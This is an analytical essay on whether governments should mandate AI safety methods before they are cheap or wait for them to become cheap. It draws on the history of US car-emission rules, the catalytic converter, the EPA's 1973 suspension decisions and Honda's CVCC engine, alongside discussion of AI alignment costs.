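# Technology-Forcing Regulation as an Alternative to Waiting for Cheap Safety Methods

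## What technology-forcing regulation is, and the case for waiting instead

When the only remedies for a known harm are expensive or unproven, lawmakers can wait for better ones or order firms to produce them. Technology-forcing regulation is a binding requirement that existing technology cannot meet, or cannot meet at acceptable cost, when lawmakers set it. They rely on the deadline to make firms develop the technology they need to comply. Under technology-following regulation, lawmakers impose a requirement only after someone has shown that compliant technology exists at reasonable cost.

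American rules on car pollution at first followed existing technology and later forced carmakers to develop new technology. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emissions controls on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers answered that such a rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Congress took the opposite view in the 1970 Clean Air Act, which ordered a 90% cut in new cars' emissions even though it was unclear how carmakers would achieve it.

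Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence, where the remedy is unproven as well as costly. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, fear that their companies' unreleased models are too unsafe to release, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. AI regulation is too new to show whether waiting or forcing works better, so most of the evidence comes from cars, power plants, refrigerants and chemicals, where there are decades of results from mandates.

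### The basic terms

The UN's climate panel (IPCC) describes a technology-forcing standard in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) as an efficiency requirement slightly beyond what is feasible today, which the government announces now and enforces some years later. Under a technology-following standard for refrigerators, the government would instead wait until shops sold models that met the requirement at an ordinary price, and only then ban the rest.

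Scholars differ on how far a standard must exceed existing technology to count as technology-forcing. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, require only that existing technology cannot meet the standard. The National Research Council defines the term more narrowly: the technology must already have worked in an experiment or a pilot, but not yet be in widespread commercial use. Under the narrower definition, ordering firms to solve a problem that nobody has solved even in a laboratory is riskier than technology forcing and distinct from it. Some AI safety problems may be of that kind.

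A performance standard sets a required result and lets the firm choose the method, as with a limit on the electricity a refrigerator may use in a year. A technology standard prescribes a particular device or method, such as five centimeters of foam in the refrigerator's door. The IPCC generally expects performance standards to cost less because each firm can choose its own cheapest method, and it warns that a firm with a prescribed device has no financial reason to look for a better one. It makes an exception when a regulator cannot easily measure the result but can easily check that the equipment is there. AI may be such a case, since an inspector can confirm that a company ran a test far more easily than they can confirm that its model is safe.

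Technology-push is public funding of research, development and demonstration, such as a grant to a laboratory working on better compressors. Demand-pull is the market that regulation or customers create for a technology. A rebate for people who buy efficient refrigerators creates demand-pull, and so does a ban on selling inefficient ones. A mandate is therefore one form of demand-pull, and much of the argument over timing concerns how much demand-pull can achieve without technology-push.

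### Research first, mandate first, or both

Advocates of waiting want governments to pay for research now and regulate once safety is cheap. They argue that costly rules create political opponents. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues wrote in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) that most proposals to regulate the largest AI models had been shelved over the tradeoff between safety and innovation. Climate policy offers a precedent for working around that resistance. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner describe in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* how California and the European Union began by supporting low-carbon industries, which lowered the cost of clean technology and created businesses with an interest in stricter rules.

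Another reason to wait is that a regulator who acts early may not know what to require, and a rule that names today's method can keep firms using it after a better one appears. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) argues that AI does not yet have its equivalent of the three-point seat belt. Scores on many safety tests rise because models become more capable, so a government that wrote those tests into law might reward gains in capability rather than safety. In the meantime, Arbel would offer tax credits, preference in government purchasing and public prizes. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, nine years before US federal law required seat belts in new cars, which shows that a firm can develop a safety technology without a mandate.

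The same history also shows a weakness of waiting. Ford sold seat belts as a $9 extra in 1956 and scaled back its safety campaign when it brought no competitive advantage. Waiting does not rule out bad lock-in either. Meckling and colleagues list lock-in among the dangers of the subsidy-led route, along with excessive profits for the industries that governments favor. And waiting may work best for those who can let someone else act first. The National Research Council notes that European regulators required new emissions technology on vehicles only after it had succeeded in the US market. They could wait partly because American regulators had already acted.

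Supporters of mandating safety methods before they are cheap argue that customers won't buy them voluntarily. A driver who pays for a cleaner exhaust gets almost none of the benefit, because the cleaner air goes to everyone else in the city. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* relates that in 1970 Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote that consumers would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars and that regulation therefore had to shape the market. If nobody will buy a safety method, firms have little reason to develop one, and a cheap version may never arrive. The IPCC cites evidence that energy research responds to prices, and describes two ways a binding target could encourage innovation. Firms that expect the target may invest before it takes effect, though some economists doubt that governments can make such announcements credible.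 Producers may also learn how to improve a technology from its early use.

*A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009) traces California's later turn to technology-forcing regulation to its experience with technology-following regulation in the early 1960s. The state would not require exhaust controls until it had certified two devices that worked at reasonable cost. It required two so that the first inventor would not gain a monopoly. The rule also gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own progress, since doing so could delay the requirement. In March 1964 the major carmakers said they could not meet the state's new standard until 1967. Three months later the state certified four devices, all from independent manufacturers, and controls became compulsory for 1966. That August the carmakers announced that they could install their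 own engine modifications, which they called superior, by the 1966 model year. They used none of the four independent devices, and many of the independent developers left the business.

In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the carmakers of conspiring since at least 1953 to eliminate competition in pollution control. The parties settled the case that October. Whether or not the carmakers conspired, waiting for proof of feasibility has a clear weakness, because the government often has to get that proof from the firms that the regulation would burden.

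John Gardner, the US secretary of health, education and welfare, told Congress in 1967 that the technology tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief Senate sponsor of the 1970 act, went further and argued that protecting health might mean asking industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time."

A regulator who follows Muskie still has to decide how strict the standard should be. The IPCC points out that regulators struggle to judge how much technical change firms can deliver at reasonable cost, so they may set a ruinous standard or a trivial one. Firms may also avoid finding better methods for fear that the regulator will then tighten the rule, which the IPCC calls a "regulatory ratchet". Regulatory hold-up is the broader case, in which firms may also hold back because failure could get them a postponement.

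The remaining position is to fund research and impose requirements together. Governments have historically steered technology by funding research directly or through tax incentives, by buying technology themselves, and by imposing technology-forcing rules. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, argues that purchasing and forcing mattered as much as funding in the second half of the twentieth century. TERI's *Low Carbon Development in China and India* treats push (such as research funding) and pull (such as requirements) as complements, and says the right mix depends on the setting. According to Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, subsidies and regulation together sharply reduced the cost of solar power, wind power and batteries, though their combined use makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

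Some evidence suggests that demand alone is not enough to produce important inventions. Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, found that filings of highly cited wind power patents, a common sign of such inventions, fell steeply just as government policy was creating a multi-billion-dollar market. A guaranteed market may encourage firms to refine and sell the design they already have. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), by the think tank ITIF, lists twelve conditions that influence whether regulation brings innovation at all. Where they are favorable, ITIF recommends long-term targets that assume falling costs, combined with technology policy.

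The three camps agree on more than they seem to. Arbel expects incentives to make later mandates more effective, and few advocates of mandates object to public research money. They disagree about whether the legislature should commit to a requirement and a date before the cheap method exists. Whether early commitment makes economic sense depends largely on how much harm accumulates during the wait and whether anyone can undo it.

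### What safety methods mean in AI, and what they cost

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety methods fall roughly into four groups. Before release, staff or outside evaluators test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. During training, developers try to instill good conduct. People write sample answers and rank the model's own attempts, and further training moves the model toward the answers they prefer. To prevent misuse, developers run separate programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that read requests and replies and block harmful ones. Developers also monitor what a model does in use, and sometimes examine its internal computations, for signs of misconduct. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace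 the Frontier, Part 2* that control also depends on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

AI researchers call the added burden of all this an alignment tax, where alignment means making a system act as people intend. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides it into lost performance, development expense and delay. Computing power affects the first two, because a developer can often recover lost performance by using more computation. If a safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original, it uses twice the computation, and the tax is 100%.

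Running safeguards takes computing power too. OpenAI uses a model that reasons through its written safety policies before judging content, and *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) disclosed that this reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. The computing power that safeguards need can fall quickly. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers against attempts to extract weapons information increased computing use by 23.7%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic's engineers then built a first check that needs little computing power because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. Only suspicious conversations go on to a more demanding classifier, and the increase is now about 1%.

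Customers notice lost capability. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the rivals gained wider adoption, although Leike cautions that the products differed in other ways. But safety training can also improve a product. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to models of similar size without such training.

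Leike roughly guesses that the staff, human feedback and computing for InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took about nine months, and later models took about three because OpenAI could reuse data and code. Developers can also choose to delay a model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns.

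Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax, as markovial and Dakara explain on the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site. One is to make companies and governments willing to pay it, and the other is to reduce it. This is close to the choice between mandating first and researching first. Leike thinks companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford a large tax unless someone enforces the same standard on all of them. Leike also thinks savings from practice are limited, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques. A steep fall in the cost of today's methods is therefore weak evidence about the cost of later ones, which is a problem for any proposal to wait until safety is cheap.

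### Three tests for a mandate

To tell whether a past mandate supports forcing or waiting, we need to know if innovation rose, if the cost of compliance fell, and if either would have happened without the mandate.

The innovation test has to distinguish inventing new technology from spreading existing technology. Congress created the US car-safety agency in 1966 with the power to force new technology, but Mashaw and Harfst show that in recent decades it has mostly required wider use of existing technology. Such rules can save many lives without producing the inventions needed to pass the test.

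If the industry exaggerated its forecast of compliance costs, comparing the final cost with that forecast will make the mandate look more successful than it was. A record of what compliance actually cost in successive years is better evidence.

The counterfactual test is the hardest, because nobody can observe the same industry without the rule. Researchers instead have to rely on firms or countries outside the mandate, trends from before it, or work already under way when it arrived. The answer may also differ between a technology's start and its later development. Johnson concludes that carmakers were unlikely to have tackled emissions without regulation, but that engineers then pursued computer control of the engine as an interesting problem in its own right. Anthropic's classifiers became far cheaper although no statute required that particular safeguard. If one had passed a year earlier,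 it might well have received the credit.

California's experience in 1964 gives a mixed result on these tests. Independent firms did invent, hoping for the market the state had promised. The carmakers produced their alternative within two months of the certification, too soon to have developed it from scratch, so the requirement probably hastened its sale rather than its invention.

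## The 1970 Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

California had waited for proof that devices worked in 1964, but Congress did not. Under the 1970 Clean Air Act, 1975-model cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed, and 1976 models had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars did. Carbon monoxide is poisonous, and hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides react in sunlight to form smog. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converted the percentages into limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles.

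Cars sold in 1970 already had some emission controls. Compared with an uncontrolled car, the new limits required cuts of about 95% in hydrocarbons and 96% in carbon monoxide. Most of the figures below come from an April 1973 EPA ruling in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). The limits for 1970 and 1981 come from Chen, Abeles and colleagues' *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (2004).

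| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits, 1970 | 4.1 | 34 | none |
| Federal limits, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1975 and 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim federal limits, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limits, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Federal limits, 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

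### How the catalysts work

An oxidation catalyst finishes the burning that the engine leaves incomplete. The exhaust flows through a ceramic honeycomb, or a bed of pellets, with a porous coating that holds tiny particles of platinum and palladium. Oxygen molecules land on the metal and split into single atoms. Carbon monoxide that lands beside them picks up an atom and leaves as carbon dioxide. Hydrocarbons break apart and leave as carbon dioxide and water. The reactions don't consume the metal, so a small amount can clean a car's exhaust for years.

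These reactions need spare oxygen, which an air pump can supply, and a temperature of a few hundred degrees Celsius. A cold catalyst does almost nothing, so engineers also had to shorten the minutes of high emissions after a cold start, using chokes that released quickly and intake manifolds that heated up fast. The EPA estimated that even a mediocre catalyst, once warm, would destroy 80% of the carbon monoxide and about half of the hydrocarbons.

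Refiners had long added lead to gasoline to stop engines from knocking, but lead disables a catalytic converter. Lead from the exhaust settles on the catalyst's metal and covers the places where the reactions happen, a process engineers call poisoning. The car drives as well as before, but the catalyst no longer cleans the exhaust. The EPA therefore had to regulate the oil industry as well as the carmakers. It required gasoline with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon to be on general sale by July 1974. Chrysler expected this to add 4 cents to the price of a gallon. A consultants' study that the EPA considered better documented put the extra production cost at less than a quarter of a cent per gallon.

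An oxidation catalyst cannot remove nitrogen oxides, because they have to lose oxygen rather than gain it. The three-way catalyst, which came into general use around 1981, carries out both reactions at once. It adds rhodium, which helps strip the oxygen from nitrogen oxides. That oxygen combines with carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and the exhaust leaves as nitrogen, carbon dioxide and water.

The exchange works only when the engine burns very close to 14.7 parts of air to one part of gasoline by weight. With more air, the carbon monoxide reacts with free oxygen and the nitrogen oxides remain. With less, there is too little oxygen to react with all the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. The carburetors of the early 1970s could not hold the mixture that steady. A three-way system therefore has an oxygen sensor in the exhaust, whose voltage jumps when the mixture crosses the right ratio. An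 electronic controller reads the voltage and continually adds or cuts fuel in response.

### Refusal in 1972

In 1970 Lee Iacocca, then executive vice president of Ford, claimed that the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy" (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). Ernest Starkman, a General Motors (GM) vice president, told a Senate hearing in 1972 that the 1975 limits did not seem warranted to protect health. The next year Chrysler ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* warning that the rules could add $1,300 to the cost of buying and driving a car over five years.

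In case companies could not meet the 1975 limits, Congress included a suspension clause that let the EPA postpone them once, for one year, if four conditions held: the delay was essential to the public interest, the company had tried in good faith to comply, the company had shown that effective technology was not available in time, and the National Academy of Sciences had not found otherwise. Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and GM followed within weeks.

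The EPA then had to judge what the industry could do, and the 1969 antitrust settlement made that harder. The consent decree barred the carmakers from exchanging confidential technical information about emission controls and from submitting joint statements on emission standards to regulators. This effectively ended joint research, so each company tested its own designs in its own way, and the EPA received no pooled test data or common estimate of what was feasible. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, complained that many results came from the wrong test procedure, that companies seldom repeated their tests, and that they often failed to describe the car. The decree was probably not the only cause of the poor data, since a company that wanted a delay had little reason to submit clear evidence of success.

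*International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (Leventhal, 1973), the appeals court opinion, reports that Ruckelshaus had data on 500 test cars. Only one car had met the limits, and none had done so over 50,000 miles. The EPA's staff therefore predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. The National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5, meaning that emissions would more than double as the catalyst aged. The EPA used factors of about 0.8 for Ford, meaning that the car would become cleaner. GM had barely tested the most promising type of catalyst, so the staff took the untreated exhaust of one GM engine and calculated what a catalyst from the supplier Engelhard, tested mostly on Fords, would have done to it.

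In May 1972 Ruckelshaus refused all five applications. The finding that the three big carmakers could comply rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car.

### International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus

The four American companies appealed, and in February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. Judge Leventhal rejected GM's claim that technology counted as "available" only if it already existed when a company applied, because the companies' own engineers admitted that they could keep improving a system during the two years before production. The EPA could therefore rely on predictions. But the carmakers had produced results from real cars, and to override those results the EPA had to show that its method of prediction was reliable. Leventhal found that it had not, because the method relied on too many unexplained assumptions.

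The court also compared the harm that each of the two possible mistakes would do. If the EPA granted a delay that the industry did not need, the harm to air quality would be small, because 1974 cars already emitted 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. If the EPA refused a delay and the companies then failed to meet the standards, the law in theory allowed the agency to shut them down. Nobody believed it would, because about one American job in seven depended on car production.

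George Allen, an EPA official, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If refusing a delay proved to be a mistake, the agency could relax the limits later, but it could not take back a delay that companies had relied on. Leventhal answered that a late relaxation would punish whichever company had done most to comply. Ford, which seemed to be ahead, would have paid to build cleaner cars that cost more and drove worse, and would then have had to compete with a company that the EPA had excused. Companies that expect such a relaxation have a reason not to be first, which is one form of regulatory hold-up. The court therefore told the EPA to treat a wrong refusal as the more serious error.

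Leventhal described the suspension clause in the opinion as a safety valve that made a drastic standard easier to defend, and warned that a one-year delay did not justify any further delay.

### What the suppliers knew

Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March 1973, and by then the technology had improved. GM had driven six cars for the full 50,000 miles, and three met the limits at the end. Starkman now testified, "We are on a very steep learning curve." Using a more cautious statistical method, the EPA's staff concluded that GM could meet the 1975 limits on at least 93% of its sales, Ford on 55%, American Motors and International Harvester on 26% and Chrysler on none. That was about two-thirds of the market, which Ruckelshaus did not think was enough.

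Much of the progress came from suppliers. Corning made ceramic honeycombs, and Engelhard and the British firm Johnson Matthey developed the precious-metal coatings. Universal Oil Products and W. R. Grace also worked on catalysts. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) reports that, of the fifteen firms with the most emission-control patents between 1970 and 1998, ten were suppliers and five were carmakers.

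Suppliers could have given the EPA some of the information it lacked, since a strict deadline would create their market. But they also needed the carmakers' orders. An Engelhard representative testified that Chrysler had declined to buy Engelhard's catalysts partly because Engelhard had spoken so forcefully at the 1972 hearings. Ruckelshaus ordered Chrysler to hand over documents, which filled six volumes. Chrysler had preferred Engelhard's honeycomb catalysts in the spring of 1972, but that September it chose Universal Oil Products, whose honeycomb catalyst it had never tested on a vehicle. Chrysler was also spending between a tenth and a sixth as much on emission control as Ford or GM. Whatever Chrysler's motive, a supplier with so few possible customers had reason to be careful about what it told the government.

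By 1973 the main worry was production. The industry would need more than ten million catalysts for the 1975 model year, and nobody had mass-produced them. Companies had ordered factories and tools before finishing the designs. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted the carmakers' warnings of stoppages if they had been the only ones. But Walker Manufacturing, which made the catalysts' containers, gave a stronger warning, and W. R. Grace agreed more mildly. He gave the suppliers' testimony weight because they would lose money from a delay. The Chrysler affair gives some reason to doubt this reasoning, since suppliers may also have wanted to please their customers.

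### Interim limits, then more delay

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus suspended the original limits for a year and replaced them with two sets of interim limits. The national limits were about half those for 1974, and he expected most models to meet them without a catalyst. California's were strict enough to require catalysts on all new passenger cars sold there, roughly a tenth of national sales. Using California as the trial market meant that every company had to learn to make catalysts for its whole range. Under a single national limit between the two, the companies furthest behind would have needed the most catalysts and the leaders might have needed none. Ford and GM thought the small scale would add no more than $45 to the price of a car.

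Chen and colleagues describe how most manufacturers fitted catalysts to meet the national limits too. One reason was that a catalyst cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, which lets engineers tune the engine for fuel economy. Another was probably that the companies had already committed to catalyst factories to be ready for the original deadline. If so, the 1972 refusal had a large effect even though it did not survive in court.

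The 1975 catalysts brought cars 83% of the way to the final goal, according to a statement in the Congressional Record, but the rest took much longer. Carmakers argued that stricter limits would force them to drop models and lay off workers during a slump. In June 1975 the White House asked Congress to modify the limits, citing better fuel economy and possible health risks from the catalysts themselves (White House, 1975). In 1977 Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. The EPA then granted waivers that let about a third of 1981 and 1982 gasoline cars emit up to twice the normal carbon monoxide limit. The federal nitrogen oxide limit did not reach 0.4 until 1994, 18 years after the original deadline.

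The short deadline also influenced which technology the industry adopted. Leventhal noted that Congress had hoped to push the industry toward new kinds of engine. Honda's new engine met the 1975 limits without a catalyst, and Ruckelshaus accepted that it seemed to be the better technology. But he thought other companies would need well over five years to retool for it, whereas they could fit a catalyst to the exhaust pipe of the engines they already made. A later deadline might have favored a more thorough redesign, but it would also have given companies more time to delay.

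### Did the law produce the invention?

The catalytic converter was older than the 1970 Act. Eugène Houdry, a French-born engineer, developed catalytic mufflers in Pennsylvania around 1950 and patented a design in 1956. The mufflers worked on forklifts and other machines that ran indoors on unleaded fuel, but leaded gasoline ruined them on ordinary cars. Several of the devices California certified in 1964 were also catalytic. A critic can fairly say that Congress made companies use an invention they already had.

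The basic chemistry was known before 1970, but Houdry had no lead-free fuel for ordinary drivers and no catalyst that had lasted 50,000 miles on a car. Only the government could ensure that unleaded gasoline was sold everywhere, because refiners had no reason to sell it before there were cars that needed it, and carmakers could not sell such cars without it. Durability came from development work under the deadline, much of it in the 11 months between the two EPA decisions. The three-way catalyst, with its sensor and electronic control, came later. The catalyst of 1970 therefore fits even the National Research Council's narrower definition of technology forcing.

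Europe is a rough comparison. European companies fitted catalysts to the cars they exported to the United States, but most new cars in Western Europe lacked them until European rules tightened around 1990. So the catalyst did not spread widely there without stricter rules, even after it was proven and mass-produced.

Patent records allow a more systematic test of whether regulation increased invention. Lee and colleagues searched US patents by keyword and patent class, read the abstracts, and identified 2,108 emission-control patents that firms applied for between 1968 and 1998. They did the same for car-safety devices such as airbags. They measured how strict the rules were by the cost of compliance, and tested whether firms patented more in the year after that cost rose. Their model accounted for the general trend in car patents.

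For emission controls, they found no significant link between cost and patenting, but patenting was unusually high in the 1970s and 1990s, when the government was tightening the limits, and low in the 1980s, when it was not. It peaked in 1976 or 1977, a few years before the limits of 1980 and 1981, and again in 1992 or 1993, just before those of 1994. They argue that the 1980s, when costs were high but there were no new rules, hid the effect of cost. That is plausible, but the pattern over time is weaker evidence than a direct link would have been, because anything else that changed in the same years, such as the price of oil or electronics, could have contributed.

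In their companion study, which used 2,098 patents from 1970 to 1998, Lee and colleagues let the effect of cost differ from period to period. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, among both carmakers and suppliers. However, they had assumed that the cost of the devices stayed constant from 1970 to 1972 and from 1984 to 1994. Cost therefore hardly varied within the two periods in which they found an effect, so the result may reflect little more than high patenting in those years. They also found that the rules made American firms more inventive relative to foreign ones, but only before 1975. The journal version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), reaches much the same conclusions.

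Neither set of patents covers a period without regulation, because California's exhaust limits applied from the 1966 model year and federal limits from 1968. The studies can therefore compare strict periods with lax ones, but they cannot show what firms would have invented without any rules. Patent counts also give a small adjustment to a choke the same weight as a new catalyst. Still, the timing of the patents fits the rules well. It would be a strange coincidence if firms had twice lost interest in emission controls for other reasons just when the government stopped tightening the limits.

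### What the controls cost per car

In 1973 the National Academy of Sciences expected a 1975 car with a catalyst to cost about $160 more than a 1973 car with the older controls, including $57 for the catalyst itself. Chrysler's figure of $1,300 covered five years of fuel and maintenance as well as equipment, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues reviewed several rules and found that regulators usually underestimated costs and carmakers usually overestimated them, and that the carmakers' errors were larger.

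Actual costs rose as the limits tightened, with a jump in 1975 from the oxidation catalyst and a steeper one in the early 1980s from the three-way catalyst and its electronics. In a 1990 study, the EPA estimated that the equipment needed to cut emissions 90% from pre-1970 levels cost $746 per car. Chen and colleagues collected several estimates for 1981 cars, which range from about $875 to $1,350 in 2002 dollars. One study they cite suggests that manufacturers absorbed the whole cost at first and passed about two-thirds of it on to buyers the following year.

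Before 1981 the limits kept changing, so a rising cost per car doesn't show whether a given level of control was getting cheaper. The years from 1981 to 1994 are a better test because federal limits barely changed. Chen and colleagues found that costs fell slightly over that period, which they attribute to better design and manufacturing. In the EPA figures that Lee and colleagues used, device costs stayed flat after 1984.

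The next round of limits required new cars from 1994 to emit 35% less hydrocarbons and 60% less nitrogen oxides than in 1990. The EPA put the extra cost at about $97 per car. This was much less than the cost of removing the first 90%, although engineers usually expect the last part of a pollutant to be the most expensive to remove. The cost was probably lower because cars already had the catalyst, the sensor and the computer, and engineers only had to improve them.

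## Honda's engine and other rival proofs that a standard could be met

While American carmakers were telling the EPA that their catalysts would not last 50,000 miles, Honda had cars on the road that did not need a catalyst. Honda, then a small carmaker better known for motorcycles, stood to gain if the government kept the emissions limits, and its results were evidence that the limits could be met.

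### How the engine worked

A gasoline engine can emit less of all three pollutants if it burns a lean mixture, one with plenty of spare air. The extra oxygen burns up carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and the flame is cooler, so less of the nitrogen and oxygen in the air combines into nitrogen oxides. In *The Timing of Technological Innovation*, Zhu, Takeishi and Yonekura (2006) estimate that this reduction requires about 20 parts of air to one of fuel, compared with about 15 for the best mix of power and economy. But a very lean mixture is hard to light and burns unsteadily.

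Honda's solution was the Compound Vortex Controlled Combustion (CVCC) engine. Each cylinder had a second, much smaller chamber that held the spark plug. A separate carburetor fed a rich mixture into this chamber through a small third valve, while the main carburetor fed a lean mixture into the cylinder. The spark easily lit the rich mixture, which sent a jet of flame into the cylinder and lit the lean mixture. The lean mixture burned slowly, which limited nitrogen oxides and gave carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons time to burn inside the engine. Engineers call this a stratified-charge engine because the mixture is richer in one place than another.

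Honda kept an ordinary engine block, pistons and spark plugs, and changed only the cylinder head, manifolds and carburetor. Its founder, Soichiro Honda, believed in cleaning up combustion itself instead of treating the exhaust. He also had commercial reasons, since the company was behind others in catalysts, made so few models that it could afford a new engine, and wanted to restore its reputation after a damaging recall in 1969.

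### The test results

The figures below are mostly Honda's own, as of November 24, 1972. They come from *Potential of Spark-Ignition Internal-Combustion Engines Passing Emission Certification for 1975 and 1976*, by the National Academy of Sciences' committee on vehicle emissions. The Vega was a small Chevrolet that Honda converted.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
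|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Honda Civic, average of 25 cars | 0.23 | 2.41 | 0.95 |
| Improved Civic, average of 25 cars | 0.21 | 2.33 | 0.75 |
| Most developed Civic, one car | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.43 |
| Honda test car after 50,000 miles | 0.26 | 2.6 | 0.99 |
| Chevrolet Vega, original engine | 2.13 | 10.6 | 3.80 |
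| Chevrolet Vega, improved CVCC | 0.26 | 2.62 | 1.16 |

The first group of Civics beat the 1975 hydrocarbon limit by 44% and the carbon monoxide limit by 29%. Three cars completed 50,000 miles and passed every check. Honda upgraded two of them partway through, and the third covered its distance on rollers instead of a track, which somewhat weakens the evidence. *An evaluation of three Honda compound vortex controlled combustion (CVCC) powered vehicles* (Austin, 1972) describes the EPA's own tests on three cars. In December 1972, the CVCC became the first engine to pass the EPA's test against the 1975 limits.

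Scholars disagree about how easily Honda's engine met the 1975 limits. Zhu and colleagues write that it barely passed, after delicate adjustments, and had serious drawbacks in power and fuel economy. The National Academies reported that the cars passed with ease, with a slight loss of power and almost no change in fuel economy. Emissions also varied much less from car to car than in mass-produced conventional cars. The measurements support the Academies on the 1975 limits, but only one specially developed car came close to the 1976 limit on nitrogen oxides.

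### The argument over larger cars

American carmakers answered that an engine for small cars proved little about their own engines. Richard Gerstenberg, GM's chairman, supposedly said the design might work on "some little toy motorcycle engine" but had no potential for GM. Jalopnik's *When Honda Gave GM One Of History's Most Amazing Smackdowns* traces the usual version of the story to a former Honda sales representative, so the wording is uncertain.

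Soichiro Honda bought a 1973 Chevrolet Impala, a full-size car with a 5.7-liter V8 engine, and had it flown to Japan. His engineers fitted new cylinder heads, a new intake manifold and extra carburetion, then sent the car to the Environmental Protection Agency's laboratory in Michigan. The agency published the results that October in *An evaluation of a 350 CID Compound Vortex Controlled Combustion (CVCC) powered Chevrolet Impala* (1973).

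The converted Impala met the 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without a catalyst and without losing power. But it emitted more nitrogen oxides than the standard car, according to Curbside Classic's *1973 Chevrolet Impala Sport Coupe* (2016). Honda had removed the valve that recirculates exhaust gas to cool the flame, which probably explains part of the increase.

The fuel economy results conflict. Curbside Classic, a car-history site, describes the conversion's economy as the same or slightly better, but a reader there cited the EPA's steady-speed figures. At 45 miles per hour, the converted car got 14.7 miles per gallon and the standard car got 19.3. At 60 miles per hour, the figures were 15.9 and 18.0. The two cars had different axles, which made the converted engine turn about 13% faster at any given speed, so the comparison exaggerates any fuel economy penalty from the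 new engine.

The Vega and Impala results largely refuted the claim that the design could not work in a larger engine, but they did not show that GM could convert its factories in time. In his April 1973 ruling, Ruckelshaus accepted that stratified-charge, rotary and diesel engines could all meet the 1975 limits. But the appeals court had told him to consider whether the industry could satisfy "basic demand" for new cars, and he found that cars with these engines could meet only a fraction of it. The Impala results came six months after the ruling and probably would not have changed it anyway.

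Ruckelshaus expected Honda and Mazda, which made the rotary engine, to sell many of their cars in California, where his interim limits required most companies to use catalysts. He thought this competition would hold down the price of catalyst-equipped cars and let buyers compare the technologies.

### How Japan used the same evidence

In 1972 Japan adopted limits equivalent to the American ones. Its limit on nitrogen oxides, due to take effect in 1976, was 0.25 grams per kilometer, equivalent to the American 0.4 grams per mile. In June 1974 Toyota and Nissan asked the government to postpone it indefinitely. Honda and Mazda instead proposed an interim limit of 0.6 grams per kilometer. The 1972 Civics had emitted about 0.59 grams per kilometer on the American test. The Japanese test was different, so the comparison is rough, but Honda seems to have been recommending a limit it could already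 meet.

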